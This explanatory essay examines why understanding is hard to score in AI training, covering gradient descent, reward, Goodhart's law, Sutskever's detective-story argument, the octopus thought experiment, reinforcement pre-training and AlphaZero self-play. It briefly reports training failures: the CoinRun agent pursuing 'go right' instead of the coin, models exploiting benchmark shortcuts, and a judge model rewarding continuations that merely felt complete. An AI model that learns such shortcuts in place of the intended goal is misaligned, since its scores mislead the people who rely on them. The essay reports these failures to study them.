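# Training AI systems to understand: automatic scores, human judgement and the cost of checking comprehension

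## How selection trains a machine, and why understanding is hard to score

In machine learning, a computer improves at a task through scored experience instead of written instructions. A training procedure adjusts the system in small steps and keeps the adjustments that improve a number called the training signal. For some tasks, a computer can calculate this number without human help and at almost no cost. It can score a chess game by whether it was won, lost or drawn, and a guess at the next word of a document by comparing it with the actual word. Nobody has found an equally cheap way to score whether a system understands what it is dealing with. People who know a subject can often tell, but they are slow and expensive, and they make mistakes. Researchers disagree about how serious this gap is and whether it can be closed.

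The basic scheme goes back to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), in which the British mathematician Alan Turing asked how anyone might program a machine to converse well enough to pass for a person. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that at this rate sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they threw nothing away. He wanted a quicker method, so he suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind, which might need rather little mechanism, and then educating it.

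Turing did not expect anyone to get the child machine right at the first attempt, so he proposed that an experimenter build one, teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the "judgment of the experimenter" as natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage, and an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can think of a mutation to fix it instead of waiting for a random one.

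Turing also saw a limit to teaching by reward and punishment. If the teacher has no other way to communicate with the pupil, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. He gave the example of a child learning to recite the poem "Casabianca" through a game of Twenty Questions, who would be very sore by the end if every "no" were a blow. Turing therefore also wanted "unemotional" channels, such as a language in which the teacher could give orders.

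### Loss, gradients and reward

Neural networks now learn in roughly this way. A neural network is a large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights to lower a score for how wrong the output was, called the loss, or to raise a score for how good it was, called the reward.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, explained the mechanics in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with the writer Yascha Mounk. A network that should say whether a picture contains a bird starts with random weights, so it might answer "50 percent bird" for a picture of a bird. Raising one weight very slightly might move that answer to 50.001 percent. The same change may worsen the answers for other pictures, so it is tested on a few hundred and kept if it helps overall. Hinton called this a kind of evolutionary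 learning, with each change acting as a small mutation. It would work, but it would take billions of years, because a large network has hundreds of billions of weights and each change to each weight needs its own experiment.

Gradient descent replaces the experiments with a calculation. For every weight at once, calculus gives the slope of the loss: whether raising that weight would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. The full list of slopes is the gradient, and the update rule is short:

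new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

Backpropagation is the algorithm that finds the slopes. It runs the picture forward through the network, calculates the gap between the output and the right answer (if the network output 55 percent for a real bird, the gap is 45 points), and sends that gap backward along the same connections. Hinton said that with a billion connections, this is a billion times faster than testing them one at a time. 3Blue1Brown's *Neural Networks*, a set of lessons, uses a small network whose gradient has 13,002 entries. If the entry for one weight is 3.2 and for another 0.1, the loss is 32 times as sensitive to the first weight, so training changes the first weight 32 times as much.

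Gradient descent is clearly like selection in one respect, since a change is made because it improves the score, and nobody needs to know why it does. Evolutionary methods even estimate the gradient roughly, by trying variants and comparing their scores. But natural selection needs a population and discards the losers, whereas gradient descent keeps a single network and computes which way to move it. The similarity matters more here. If two possible changes improve the score equally, the score provides no basis for choosing between them, even if one would give the network a real grasp of birds and the other a habit of looking for blue sky. The design of the network may still favour one of them.

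For language, the usual score is prediction loss, the penalty a model receives for giving low probability to the word that came next. If the model gave that word probability *p*, the penalty in bits is −log₂ *p*. The penalty is one bit for a probability of one half and about ten bits for a probability of one in a thousand. People have to label pictures of birds by hand, but the next word of a document is already there, as Hinton pointed out, so a language model can have trillions of examples without anyone marking them.

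Reinforcement learning is used when there is no right answer to compare an attempt against, only a judgement of how it turned out. The system tries things, and the attempts that earn more reward become more likely. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay comparing slow and fast kinds of learning, reproduces the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's account of a network that learned the video game Pong. The network plays 100 games of about 200 frames each, making 20,000 decisions to move up or down. If it wins 12 games, the training procedure makes all 2,400 decisions from those games slightly more probable and all 17,600 from the lost games slightly less. Many of these adjustments are wrong. For example, a perfect return early in a lost game is treated as a mistake. Over thousands of games the errors average out, because returning the ball raises the chance of winning. After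 three nights of training on a laptop, Karpathy's network played slightly better than the computer opponent it trained against.

*Models Don't "Get Reward"*, a 2022 post, argues that in ordinary reinforcement learning the network never receives the reward. The training procedure uses the reward afterwards, from outside the network, to alter the weights. This is more like telling a hundred dogs to sit and breeding only from those that do than like training one dog with biscuits.

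The post applies this to an experiment by Langosco and colleagues with CoinRun, a game in which an agent earns a reward by reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the experimenters moved it to the left, the agent still ran right. "Go to the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward on the training levels, so the reward could not have selected one over the other.

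### How much a score can teach

Turing's limit has a modern form. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes somebody who runs a business for years and whose only feedback is whether it went bankrupt. That person has one bit of information to spread over millions of decisions. A model that writes thousands of words and then learns only "correct" or "incorrect" is in much the same position. *SRPO* (2026), a paper on training models for long chains of reasoning, states formally that a single final reward supplies a fixed number of bits however long the attempt, while a signal on every word supplies an amount that grows with the attempt's length.

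*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines, comes close to testing this. The researchers froze a model with eight billion weights and trained only a small add-on of about three million numbers. On mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers, training the add-on worked as well as retraining the whole model. The researchers had expected this because the run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, which at one bit per attempt gives only 320,000 bits to learn. By the same count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model known for learning to reason from rewards alone, received 5.3 million bits from 5.3 million attempts, which is less than a megabyte. Its training on text, like that of other large models, would have used trillions of words.

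Reinforcement learning can work well even though rewards carry little information, and *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) tries to explain why. Rewards can produce strong gains in as few as ten updates, while the same number of updates on text would achieve almost nothing. The essay's explanation is that a reward provides far less information than prediction loss, but all of it is about the task, whereas prediction loss is about guessing the next word, a goal hardly anyone cares about for its own sake. The little information in rewards is enough when the model can already almost do the task, but far too little to teach it language from nothing.

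This seems right as far as it goes, and it makes the choice of reward very important. The essay assumes, in a footnote, that the reward is perfectly specified. That is nearly true for arithmetic, but for understanding it assumes away the difficulty. A few bits of feedback may be enough if they reward the right thing, but someone has to be able to judge which answers show understanding.

### What counts as understanding

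Two pupils have learned that an object dropped from rest falls a distance of ½*gt*² in time *t*, where *g* is the strength of gravity. Both can recite the formula and put numbers into it, and they get identical marks on the exercises. The teacher then asks what changes if the object falls through air. One pupil repeats the formula. The other says that the object will fall less far than the formula gives, that the shortfall will grow as the object speeds up, and that air will slow a feather more than a stone.

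The second pupil grasps how the parts of the subject depend on one another. This is a workable definition of understanding, and it is close to what many philosophers say. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees, and people show it by answering what-if questions, handling unfamiliar cases, explaining, and spotting errors. *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, who include cognitive scientists, a philosopher and a computer scientist, reports that many accounts start from seeing how things are connected, and that the philosopher James Woodward ties this to being able to answer the question "What if things had been different?"

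Philosophers disagree about whether understanding also requires conscious experience. Older discussions tended to dismiss the idea, but some philosophers have more recently argued that understanding requires imagining, and that imagining is a conscious act. A person who knows that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth may still gain something from seeing the two represented by a bowling ball and a peppercorn. Perhaps a being without experience could not gain this. The definition above is behavioural and leaves the question open. This suits a discussion of training, because researchers have no accepted way to measure experience and so could not train for it.

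Chen and colleagues describe a machine version of the two pupils. One system, LOOK-UP, stores a table of measured falls, and another, EQUATION, computes ½*gt*². On one test LOOK-UP gets 83 percent right and EQUATION 76 percent, because the table's entries come from real falls, which are affected by air resistance, and the formula ignores it. Most people would still say that EQUATION understands falling objects better, though it has only part of the second pupil's understanding, since it too would fail the question about air. But a training procedure that kept whichever system scored higher on this test would keep LOOK-UP.

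An examiner who knows what is in LOOK-UP's table can repair the test by asking about a time that is not there, which LOOK-UP cannot answer. When a model was trained on a large part of the internet, nobody can be sure which questions are new to it, or which contain a clue to the answer that the examiner missed.

The history of the Winograd schema challenge, recounted in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?*, bears this out. Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed the test in 2012. Each item is a pair of sentences that differ by one word, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In "I poured water from the bottle into the cup until it was full", "it" is the cup, but if "full" is replaced with "empty", "it" is the bottle. The designers believed that no program could solve the items just by searching text. In a 2016 competition the winner scored 58 percent,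 hardly better than guessing. By 2021 language models scored about 97 percent on one standard set, roughly the human level.

The models may not have understood the sentences, because some items allowed a shortcut. In "The sports car passed the mail truck because it was going faster", a model can pick the sports car just because "sports car" and "fast" often occur together. Researchers at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence responded with 44,000 new items and used a simple program to weed out the easy ones. Scores dropped, then climbed back to nearly 90 percent as models grew. A follow-up study gave credit only when a model got both twin sentences in a pair right, and models again scored well below people. Those models are long out of date, and their scores don't show what current systems can do. But high scores are still hard to interpret, and each time people had to do further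 work to find out what they meant.

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for the quality one wants, as Winograd scores were for common sense. Goodhart's law, an adage that Chen and colleagues apply to understanding, holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Before anyone trains for a test, a high score may be decent evidence of understanding, because understanding is one of the more common ways to get one. Training for the test also finds the other ways, so a high score tends to become weaker evidence.

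A proxy is less dangerous when a more accurate measure can correct it. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes how researchers at the AI company DeepMind trained a population of 30 agents to play capture-the-flag in teams. The goal was to win, but agents learn slowly from a single win or loss per match, so the researchers trained them mostly on points earned during play. Because an agent could score many points and still lose, the researchers added a slower process of selection based on match results, which replaced agents that did badly with altered copies of better ones. Exam marks, benchmark scores and readers' ratings could all serve as the points when training a system to understand, but there is no equivalent of the match result to correct them.

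### The argument in four premises

The case for thinking that understanding poses a special problem for training comes to this:

1. Selection favours only what the score measures.
2. Games and text come with automatic scores.
3. No known cheap score measures understanding itself.
4. People can often recognise understanding, but they cannot judge it at the rate that training needs.

If all four hold, training strongly favours winning and predicting, and it favours understanding only as far as winning and predicting require it.

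CoinRun clearly illustrates premise 1, and *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence* gives another example. A model trained to predict the next move in every chess game on record, including amateur games, will learn to play badly as well as to play well, because predicting a beginner's blunder lowers the loss just as predicting a grandmaster's move does. A program that plays against itself, with the rules deciding who won, is not rewarded for learning the blunders.

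Few dispute Premise 2, though it covers less of language than it may seem to. Text can be used to score a model's predictions, but not whether the model has said something worthwhile. Chess has evident rules and a clear condition of success, as the essay *the data bottleneck that threatens to strangle scaling* observes, but language has neither. Karpathy made a similar distinction in a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced, saying that progress has been dramatic in programming partly because a test suite returns a plain yes or no, whereas writing is much harder to judge explicitly.

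The evidence for premise 3 is a record of failed attempts, which is weaker than a proof, so a good score that takes little effort to compute may still be found. Premise 4 rests partly on arithmetic. If an expert spent ten minutes on each of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts, the marking would take nearly 500 working years, at 1,800 hours a year. The marks would not be wholly reliable either. In the 1960s, Eliza, a simple chatbot that played a psychotherapist, gave people the sense of talking to someone who understood them, even when they knew it was a program.

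Four views differ over which of these premises to accept. Some people think that predicting text already selects for understanding. They reject premise 3, arguing that nobody can predict text really well without grasping what it is about, so prediction loss is already an easily computed score for understanding. People who want automatic checks for more tasks accept that premise 3 is true now, but expect it to matter less as verifiers (programs that check an answer) extend the list in premise 2 far beyond games. Sceptics accept all four premises and read premise 1 strictly, as saying that scores select for performance, including shortcuts, and that any understanding that comes with it arises by chance. Others accept the first three premises and say that people must do the judging, but deny that premise 4 settles the matter, because a reward model trained on a sample of human verdicts can score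 millions of attempts that no person reads.

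## The view that predicting text already selects for understanding

A language model can lower its prediction loss a good deal by learning spelling, grammar and common phrases. Supporters of this view argue that lowering it further requires the model to learn about the things the text describes.

### Prediction loss and compression

Before each word of a training text, a language model gives a probability to every word that might come next. (Models actually work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The loss for each word is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next word. The loss is 1 bit if *p* was 1/2, 2 bits if it was 1/4, 3 bits if it was 1/8, and zero if the model was certain of the word. The probabilities must add up to one, so the more probability a model gives to wrong words, the less it has left for the right one.

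The logarithm lets the losses for single words add up to the loss for a whole text. If a model assigns a probability of 1/4 to one word and 1/2 to the next, it assigns 1/8 to the pair, and the losses of 2 bits and 1 bit add up to 3 bits, the loss for 1/8. With a logarithmic loss, a model also gets the lowest average loss over many cases when its probabilities match the true frequencies. If "heads" and "tails" each follow "the coin came up" half the time, the best a model can do is assign 1/2 to each and lose 1 bit every time. Part of the loss on any text comes from this kind of unpredictability, which better understanding can't remove.

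A model's loss also measures how well it can compress text. Suppose a sender and a receiver have identical copies of a model. For each word of a book, the sender transmits only the information the receiver needs to pick out the actual word from the model's predictions. With a technique called arithmetic coding, this takes almost exactly as many bits as the model's total loss on the book. An 80,000-word novel takes up about 3.6 million bits as plain text. If a model's loss averages 4 bits a word, the novel fits into about 320,000 bits, and better prediction would make the file smaller.

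Compression matters to the argument because a rule is shorter than a list of the cases it covers. Someone storing a thousand measured falls can write down a thousand distances, or ½*gt*² and a small correction for each fall. The second file is much shorter, and only someone who has found the rule can write it. *LOOK-UP*, the table of falls that Chen and colleagues describe, beat the formula on their test, but a long table would need a much larger file than the formula and its corrections.

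Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, said that this idea guided the company from the start. In *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), the transcript of a conversation with NVIDIA's Jensen Huang, he said that anyone who compresses data really well must extract the hidden secrets in it. His early evidence was a small network that OpenAI trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. OpenAI gave it no labels showing which reviews were favourable, but one of its neurons came to track whether the reviewer was pleased. This is far from understanding a product, but it shows that training a network to predict text can produce something the score doesn't directly measure.

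### The detective story

Sutskever set out his best-known argument in Clearer Thinking's *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg. A model is given a mystery novel up to the point on the last page where the detective is about to name the culprit, and it has to predict the next word, which is the name. An attentive reader who thought hard might have narrowed the suspects to two or three. Sutskever argued that a model that can do the same must have grasped the novel's meaning in depth, because there is no other good way to guess the name.

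In a caveat relevant to premise 3, Sutskever said that understanding is a nebulous concept and that it is hard to say whether a system understands something, but very easy to measure how well it guesses the next word. Greenberg suggested that prediction therefore turns understanding into something engineers can optimise, and Sutskever agreed. He told Huang that text is a "projection of the world", so a network that predicts text accurately learns about the people and situations that produced it, in finer detail as its predictions improve.

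Predicting a text may even require more understanding than its writers had. Scientists get their results by running an experiment, but a model has to predict those results from the paper's description of it, which may take a better grasp of the science than the scientists had when they began. Training on human writing therefore does not necessarily limit a model to human level. This argument shows how much a model could gain from understanding, but not how much it will actually learn. For example, knowing how to factorise very large numbers would help a model predict a web page that lists them with their prime factors, but a model that finds no way to do so will just have a higher loss on that page.

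### How strongly the loss rewards following the plot

Suppose the novel has eight suspects. A model that has learned nothing from the plot gives each a probability of 1/8, so its loss on the culprit's name is 3 bits. A model that has solved the crime and is certain of the answer has a loss of zero on the name. Solving the crime therefore reduces the total loss of about 320,000 bits by 3 bits, or roughly one part in a hundred thousand. Narrowing the field to two suspects, which is closer to what Sutskever had in mind, reduces it by 2 bits.

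A model can save just as many bits through more routine predictions. If the novel has 5,000 commas, raising the probability of each by 0.04 percent also saves 3 bits. The score counts these bits the same as bits that depend on following the whole book. Prediction loss does reward understanding in this example, but very little compared with everything else it rewards.

Supporters reply that small gains in prediction add up. The plot affects more than one word. A culprit will dodge questions and react oddly to news, and a model that infers she is probably guilty can predict those passages better too. Keeping track of who knows what also helps predict other novels, court reports, letters and gossip. If that ability saved one bit per 100,000 words, it would save 100 million bits over ten trillion words of training text.

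The sum is right, but the total loss grows along with the savings, so their share of it stays the same. Two other arguments support the view better. First, gradient descent can learn from a small signal if it is consistent and the noise around it averages out, as happened with the badly graded moves in Karpathy's Pong game. Second, once a model predicts commas about as well as anyone could, it has to improve at something harder. A larger share of the loss it can still remove should then depend on following plots and arguments. This is a reason to expect understanding to come late in training and in large models, though only as far as the model's capacity and training examples allow.

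Correctly guessing the culprit's name is also weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. Mystery writers have habits, and a model might guess quite well by picking the helpful character who appeared early and had no apparent motive. If the novel is famous, a model that has read reviews and plot summaries can name the culprit without following the clues. Sutskever's argument therefore needs a new book with an unconventional ending. Even then, it works best for a model that predicts extremely well, since a merely good predictor may get most of its accuracy from something other than following the clues.

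Sutskever has since said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", in Dwarkesh Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, a podcast interview from November 2025. He said that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data and knows much less, but knows it "much more deeply" and avoids mistakes that the models make. He still described training text as the world projected by people onto text, so he had not given up the argument. But his remarks about generalization fit the arithmetic above, because even if perfect prediction might require understanding, a model can get much better at prediction by other means.

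### The octopus

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller object that no amount of text would be enough to produce understanding. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), they imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who message each other through an underwater cable. An octopus that is brilliant at spotting patterns taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but over time it learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

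As long as the two exchange pleasantries, A may notice nothing. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B the instructions, and asks how it turns out. The octopus does not know what a coconut or a rope is, so it cannot build the catapult or work out what would go wrong. It might still get away with replying "Cool idea, great job!", because B has said such things before. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and urgently asks for advice. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus fails here because it has learned which words go together but has never had any way to learn what they refer to.

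Bender and Koller's conclusion depends on their definition of meaning as the relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate by it, which usually concerns something outside language. Training text contains the expressions, but not the intentions or the things they concern. Bender and Koller therefore argue that a system that learns from expressions alone cannot learn meaning, however capable it is. They allow that other data, such as pictures linked to the words, could supply some of what is missing.

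The usual reply is that the octopus sees too narrow a range of text. Two islanders chatting about their day say little about bears, whereas the internet contains many descriptions of bears, sticks, injuries, ropes and catapults, and those descriptions have to fit together. In the conversation with Huang, Sutskever gave the example of colour. Models trained only on text could report that red is closer to orange than to blue, although they had never seen anything. He thought that visual information leaks into text slowly and that seeing helps a model learn faster, so the difference between text and sight is more about how much data a model needs than about what it can learn.

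Bender and Koller can accept the colour example without conceding much. An octopus could learn that "red" and "orange" appear in similar contexts and still have no idea what red looks like. Whether that matters depends on what we count as understanding. If the test is behaviour, as it was for the two pupils, then an octopus that gave sound advice about the catapult would understand a good deal, even if it had no experience of coconuts. Bender and Koller assume that it could not give such advice. This is very plausible if the octopus has heard only a few years of small talk, but if it has heard trillions of words, the assumption is a claim about what text contains that an experiment can test. Many current models also train on images, so the strictest form of the argument does not apply to them.

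### The chess records

The octopus argument is that prediction teaches too little, whereas *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence* argues that it teaches too much. The post considers a model trained on every recorded chess game, including the blunders. It grants that such a model learns abstractions and does more than memorise, but argues that the model "abstracts indiscriminately", even learning which openings were fashionable in the 1960s. To show the scale of the waste, the post compares the game records, which fill several gigabytes, with Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person, which fits into 3 or 4 megabytes, about a thousandth of the space. If the model had to learn from videos of matches instead, nearly everything it saw would be irrelevant. A seven-year-old who meets a calculus problem ignores it, but a model is penalised for every symbol it fails to predict.

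The comparison with Stockfish somewhat exaggerates the waste, because much of Stockfish's strength comes from examining a huge number of positions before each move, which takes up no room in the file. But a model still has limited capacity, and it has less left for winning if it uses some to represent the habits of weak players.

Supporters can answer part of this well, because a model that has learned both strong and weak play can be told which to produce. Chess records often give the players' ratings and the result before the moves, so a user can ask the model to continue a game between two grandmasters. Sutskever described the later stages of training to Huang in similar terms, saying that they add no new knowledge but communicate to the model which behaviour people want. Picking the most likely move also helps, because weak players blunder in different ways, and their errors can cancel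 out where their good moves agree. In an earlier interview with Patel, Sutskever rejected the claim that a next-word predictor can never surpass human performance.

Replying to a similar suggestion in the comments, the post's author said that feedback from people cannot repair a model whose abstractions are already wrong. Whether those abstractions are wrong depends on the goal. Detailed knowledge of beginners' mistakes is mostly a waste for winning at chess, but much less so for understanding it. A chess teacher needs to know what a beginner will overlook, and spotting errors is one way people show understanding. Predicting a blunder well requires recognising both the threat on the board and that this player will miss it.

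The problem is worse when the errors are not labelled. Many people have written that heavy objects fall faster because they are heavy, and a model lowers its loss by continuing their sentences with the same error. It may also have learned the correct physics from textbooks. When someone asks it a question, prediction loss has selected for the answer that kind of text would probably contain, which is not necessarily the better explanation. The post proposes using unfamiliar games to measure ability separately from these habits.

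### Rewarding thoughts that improve prediction

Ordinary training scores only the predicted word, so a model that guesses the culprit's name in a detective story gets the same credit as one that works it out. Since 2025, several groups have tried to make the training signal more informative by letting a model write out its reasoning before it predicts, then rewarding the reasoning if the prediction is good. The score is still automatic because the prediction is checked against the training text.

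*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest reward: 1 if the model's prediction exactly matches the real continuation of a text, and 0 otherwise. The model reads part of the text and writes a chain of reasoning before predicting what comes next. It makes eight attempts at each chosen position, and training reinforces the successful ones. A smaller model first filters out words that are too easy to predict.

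The researchers started with a 14-billion-weight model that could already reason, and trained it on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions. On the hardest words in unseen problems, accuracy rose from 20.4 percent with direct prediction to 23.8 percent when the trained model reasoned first. Before this training, the model got only 1.4 percent right when it reasoned first. The trained model also gained between two and three points on two broad sets of exam questions, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA.

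Dong and colleagues argue that their reward promotes deeper understanding. The gains on exam questions give this some support, but a sample of the model's reasoning gives less. The model has to continue the words "go over some" in a text about the length of vectors. Its reasoning covers which phrases are common there, such as "examples", "steps" or "methods", and what usually comes next in educational materials. This is sensible reasoning about how textbooks are written, but it hardly touches on vectors. An exact-match reward also penalizes a prediction of "examples" when the author wrote "steps", although either would have fit.

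Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, replace the yes-or-no reward with a measure of how much the thought helped:

reward = log *p*(next word | text so far, thought) − log *p̄*(next word | text so far)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gives to the actual next word after thinking, and *p̄* is the probability that a slightly older, averaged copy of the model gives without thinking. If a thought raises the probability of the culprit's name from 1/8 to 1/2, the reward is 2 bits. A thought that makes the prediction worse gets a negative reward. Averaged over the words that might really come next, the reward equals the reduction in prediction loss, so a model that maximises it is still improving its predictions, as proponents of this view recommend. The copy has to follow the model with a delay, because a frozen copy would soon become too weak for a fair comparison and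 a copy with no delay would push the difference towards zero.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues tried this on a model with 1.7 billion weights. Its average score on a set of mathematics and science tests rose from 30.3 to 36.0, compared with 30.9 after ordinary training on the same text. In a separate comparison, the method scored 43.4, while ordinary training scored 38.0 using 35 times as much text to match the computing used. In a test with equal computing, the new reward scored 42.9 and Dong and colleagues' reward scored 35.7.

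The new reward improved a 12-billion-weight model far more, from 42.8 to 61.3. But much of that lead disappeared after both versions went through the same later training in answering questions and solving problems. The version trained with the reward then scored 68.1, and the version without it scored 65.3. Perhaps the model had mostly learned early to reason before it answers, which it would have learned in later training anyway. The reward also lowered the score on AMC23, a set of competition problems, from 70.6 to 57.2 before the later training. After that training, the version without the reward did slightly better on science questions, averaged over four sampled runs.

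Either method can still reward reasoning that only states a guess. In *BOW*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this by using two models. The first reads the text and describes, in general terms, what the next word should be like. The second, which training leaves unchanged, sees only this description and predicts the word. The reward is the probability that the second model gives to the actual word, so the description must include everything relevant from the text. A small penalty applies when the second model's predictions differ from those it would have made from the text itself, which discourages the first model from just listing a few guesses.

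Shen and colleagues happened to train two models on 178 short murder mysteries, keeping about 45,000 words that an AI model had judged to need real reasoning. After this training, Qwen improved on seven of ten benchmarks and Llama on about half. Most of the gains were a point or two. Qwen's largest, from 64 to 71 percent, was on WinoGrande, a successor to the Winograd challenge with 44,000 pronoun puzzles. A variant with an exact-match reward made both models worse on almost every benchmark. None of the tests required a model to name the culprit in a mystery it had not read, which would have been the most direct check of Sutskever's example.

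The experiment also showed a conflict between reasoning well and predicting well. Human readers compared four versions of the Qwen model on 150 short passages. They rated the full method's reasoning most thorough 83 percent of the time, against 25 percent for the exact-match variant, with ties allowed. But the full method came last when readers chose which version best described the word they expected, with 41 percent against 67. Its descriptions covered every possibility, which made them too vague to be much use. Readers preferred the method's predictions when it was trained without the penalty, but found its reasoning much less thorough.

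Later work has taken the idea in two directions. *LoopRPT* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does without written thoughts and instead uses a model that passes each word through the same layers up to four times before predicting the next. Training rewards each pass for raising the probability of the right word and penalises extra passes. The larger model's accuracy on the hardest words rose from 34.5 to 38.1 percent when it used all four passes, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 81.8 to 85.4.

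Other work uses longer targets. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) has models reason about the next sentence instead of the next word. Two sentences can make the same point in different words, so grading requires judging whether they do, rather than checking for an exact match. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) give that job to a machine judge, an AI model that grades another model's work. The judge compares the original continuation, a rewritten version and the model's own attempts, each about a hundred words long. In one set of experiments, judges preferred the resulting model's writing to that of an ordinarily trained one in up to 86 percent of comparisons.

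Tan and colleagues do not always want their model to match the original text, because the original may be badly written, unsafe or false. This turns the chess-records objection into a training method. It also loses what made prediction loss attractive, because the text no longer determines which continuation is best and the training signal is only as good as the judge. When Tan and colleagues first examined their judge's verdicts, they found that it tended to prefer continuations that felt complete over ones that made sense in context, and they had to train it not to.

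## The view that more tasks can be given an automatic check

Programs can already check many of the tasks that understanding helps people do, such as solving equations and fixing software, and people who hold this view think many more tasks could be checked this way. Their favourite precedent is board games, where programs trained with automatic scoring went from random moves to superhuman play.

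### Why self-play works in board games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in 2016, after learning partly from the games of human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, saw no human games. It learned entirely through self-play, in which a system competes against copies of itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a cycle of four steps:

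1. A neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move, together with an estimate of who will win.
2. Before each move, a search program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, which takes about 0.4 seconds. It explores moves that the network rates highly, moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves it has rarely tried. It then tends to play the move it explored most.
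3. The program plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules decide the winner.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the search's preferences and its estimates come closer to the actual result. The improved network then guides the search in the next games.

Apart from a small penalty for large weights, the network's loss on a position is

loss = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*

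Here *z* is the result of the game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and *v* is the network's estimate of it. The sum is over the possible moves, where *π* is the search's probability for a move and *p* is the network's. This second term is a kind of prediction loss, like a language model's, except that AlphaGo Zero's network learned to predict the moves it would choose after a long search rather than words that people wrote.

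Imitating the search is useful because the search plays far better than the network does alone. The fully trained network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played the move it rated highest, and 5,185 with the search. A lead of 200 points means winning about 75 percent of games. The network therefore always has a stronger player to copy, and as the network improves, so does the search.

The rules of Go already determine who won. They also determine what position each move would lead to, so the program can search by trying moves before playing them.

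An evenly matched opponent also makes each result more informative. A beginner who only plays champions loses every time and learns little from the results. AlphaGo Zero played against a copy of itself, so the two sides stayed about equally strong as the program improved. Each result supplies one bit of information on average if a player wins half its games, but only about 0.08 bits if it wins one in a hundred.

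*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a new program that applied nearly the same method to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

| Program and game | Games of self-play | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go (first run) | 4.9 million | about 3 days |
| AlphaGo Zero, Go (larger network) | 29 million | about 40 days |
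| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours |

AlphaZero's training times are short because it used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games. In chess, they produced about 1,400 games a second, each scored correctly without a human marker. In a fuller evaluation the next year, *AlphaZero* (2018), Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave the training time for Go as 13 days. They also reported a 1,000-game match against the chess program Stockfish, in which AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest.

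For AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted those moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day of training. This bears on the earlier complaint about learning from chess records, because predicting human play well was clearly a different goal from winning.

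By the behavioural definition of understanding, these programs seem to have part of the understanding that a strong human player has. They cope with positions that nobody has seen, and they can search through what would follow from different moves. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later played new ones more often. Oddly, it mastered "ladders" only late in training, although human beginners learn this capturing pattern early. Neither program can explain its moves, and their training did not reward explanation. The chess players Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan studied thousands of AlphaZero's games to put its ideas into words.

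### Verifier's law and Euclid's theorem

Many tasks outside games are also much easier to check than to do. A sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) proposed a general rule he called "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. He predicted that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify.

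People can make a task easier to check by preparing in advance. Reading through code to see whether it works is tedious, but someone who writes a good set of tests can then check each program in seconds. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it, and finding out whether a diet of bison and broccoli is healthy would take years, though anyone can propose one.

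Wei breaks verifiability down into five properties. A puzzle such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven smaller ones has all five. For comparison, suppose an examiner wants to know whether a student understands Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes. The proof multiplies together any finite list of primes and adds one. None of the primes on the list divides the result, so it must have a prime factor that is not on the list. A student can memorise this proof and still wrongly believe that the result is always prime.

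- *Objective truth:* everyone agrees what a good solution is. Mathematicians agree that the proof is valid. They may disagree about whether a student understands it if she can repeat it but can't adapt it to a similar theorem.
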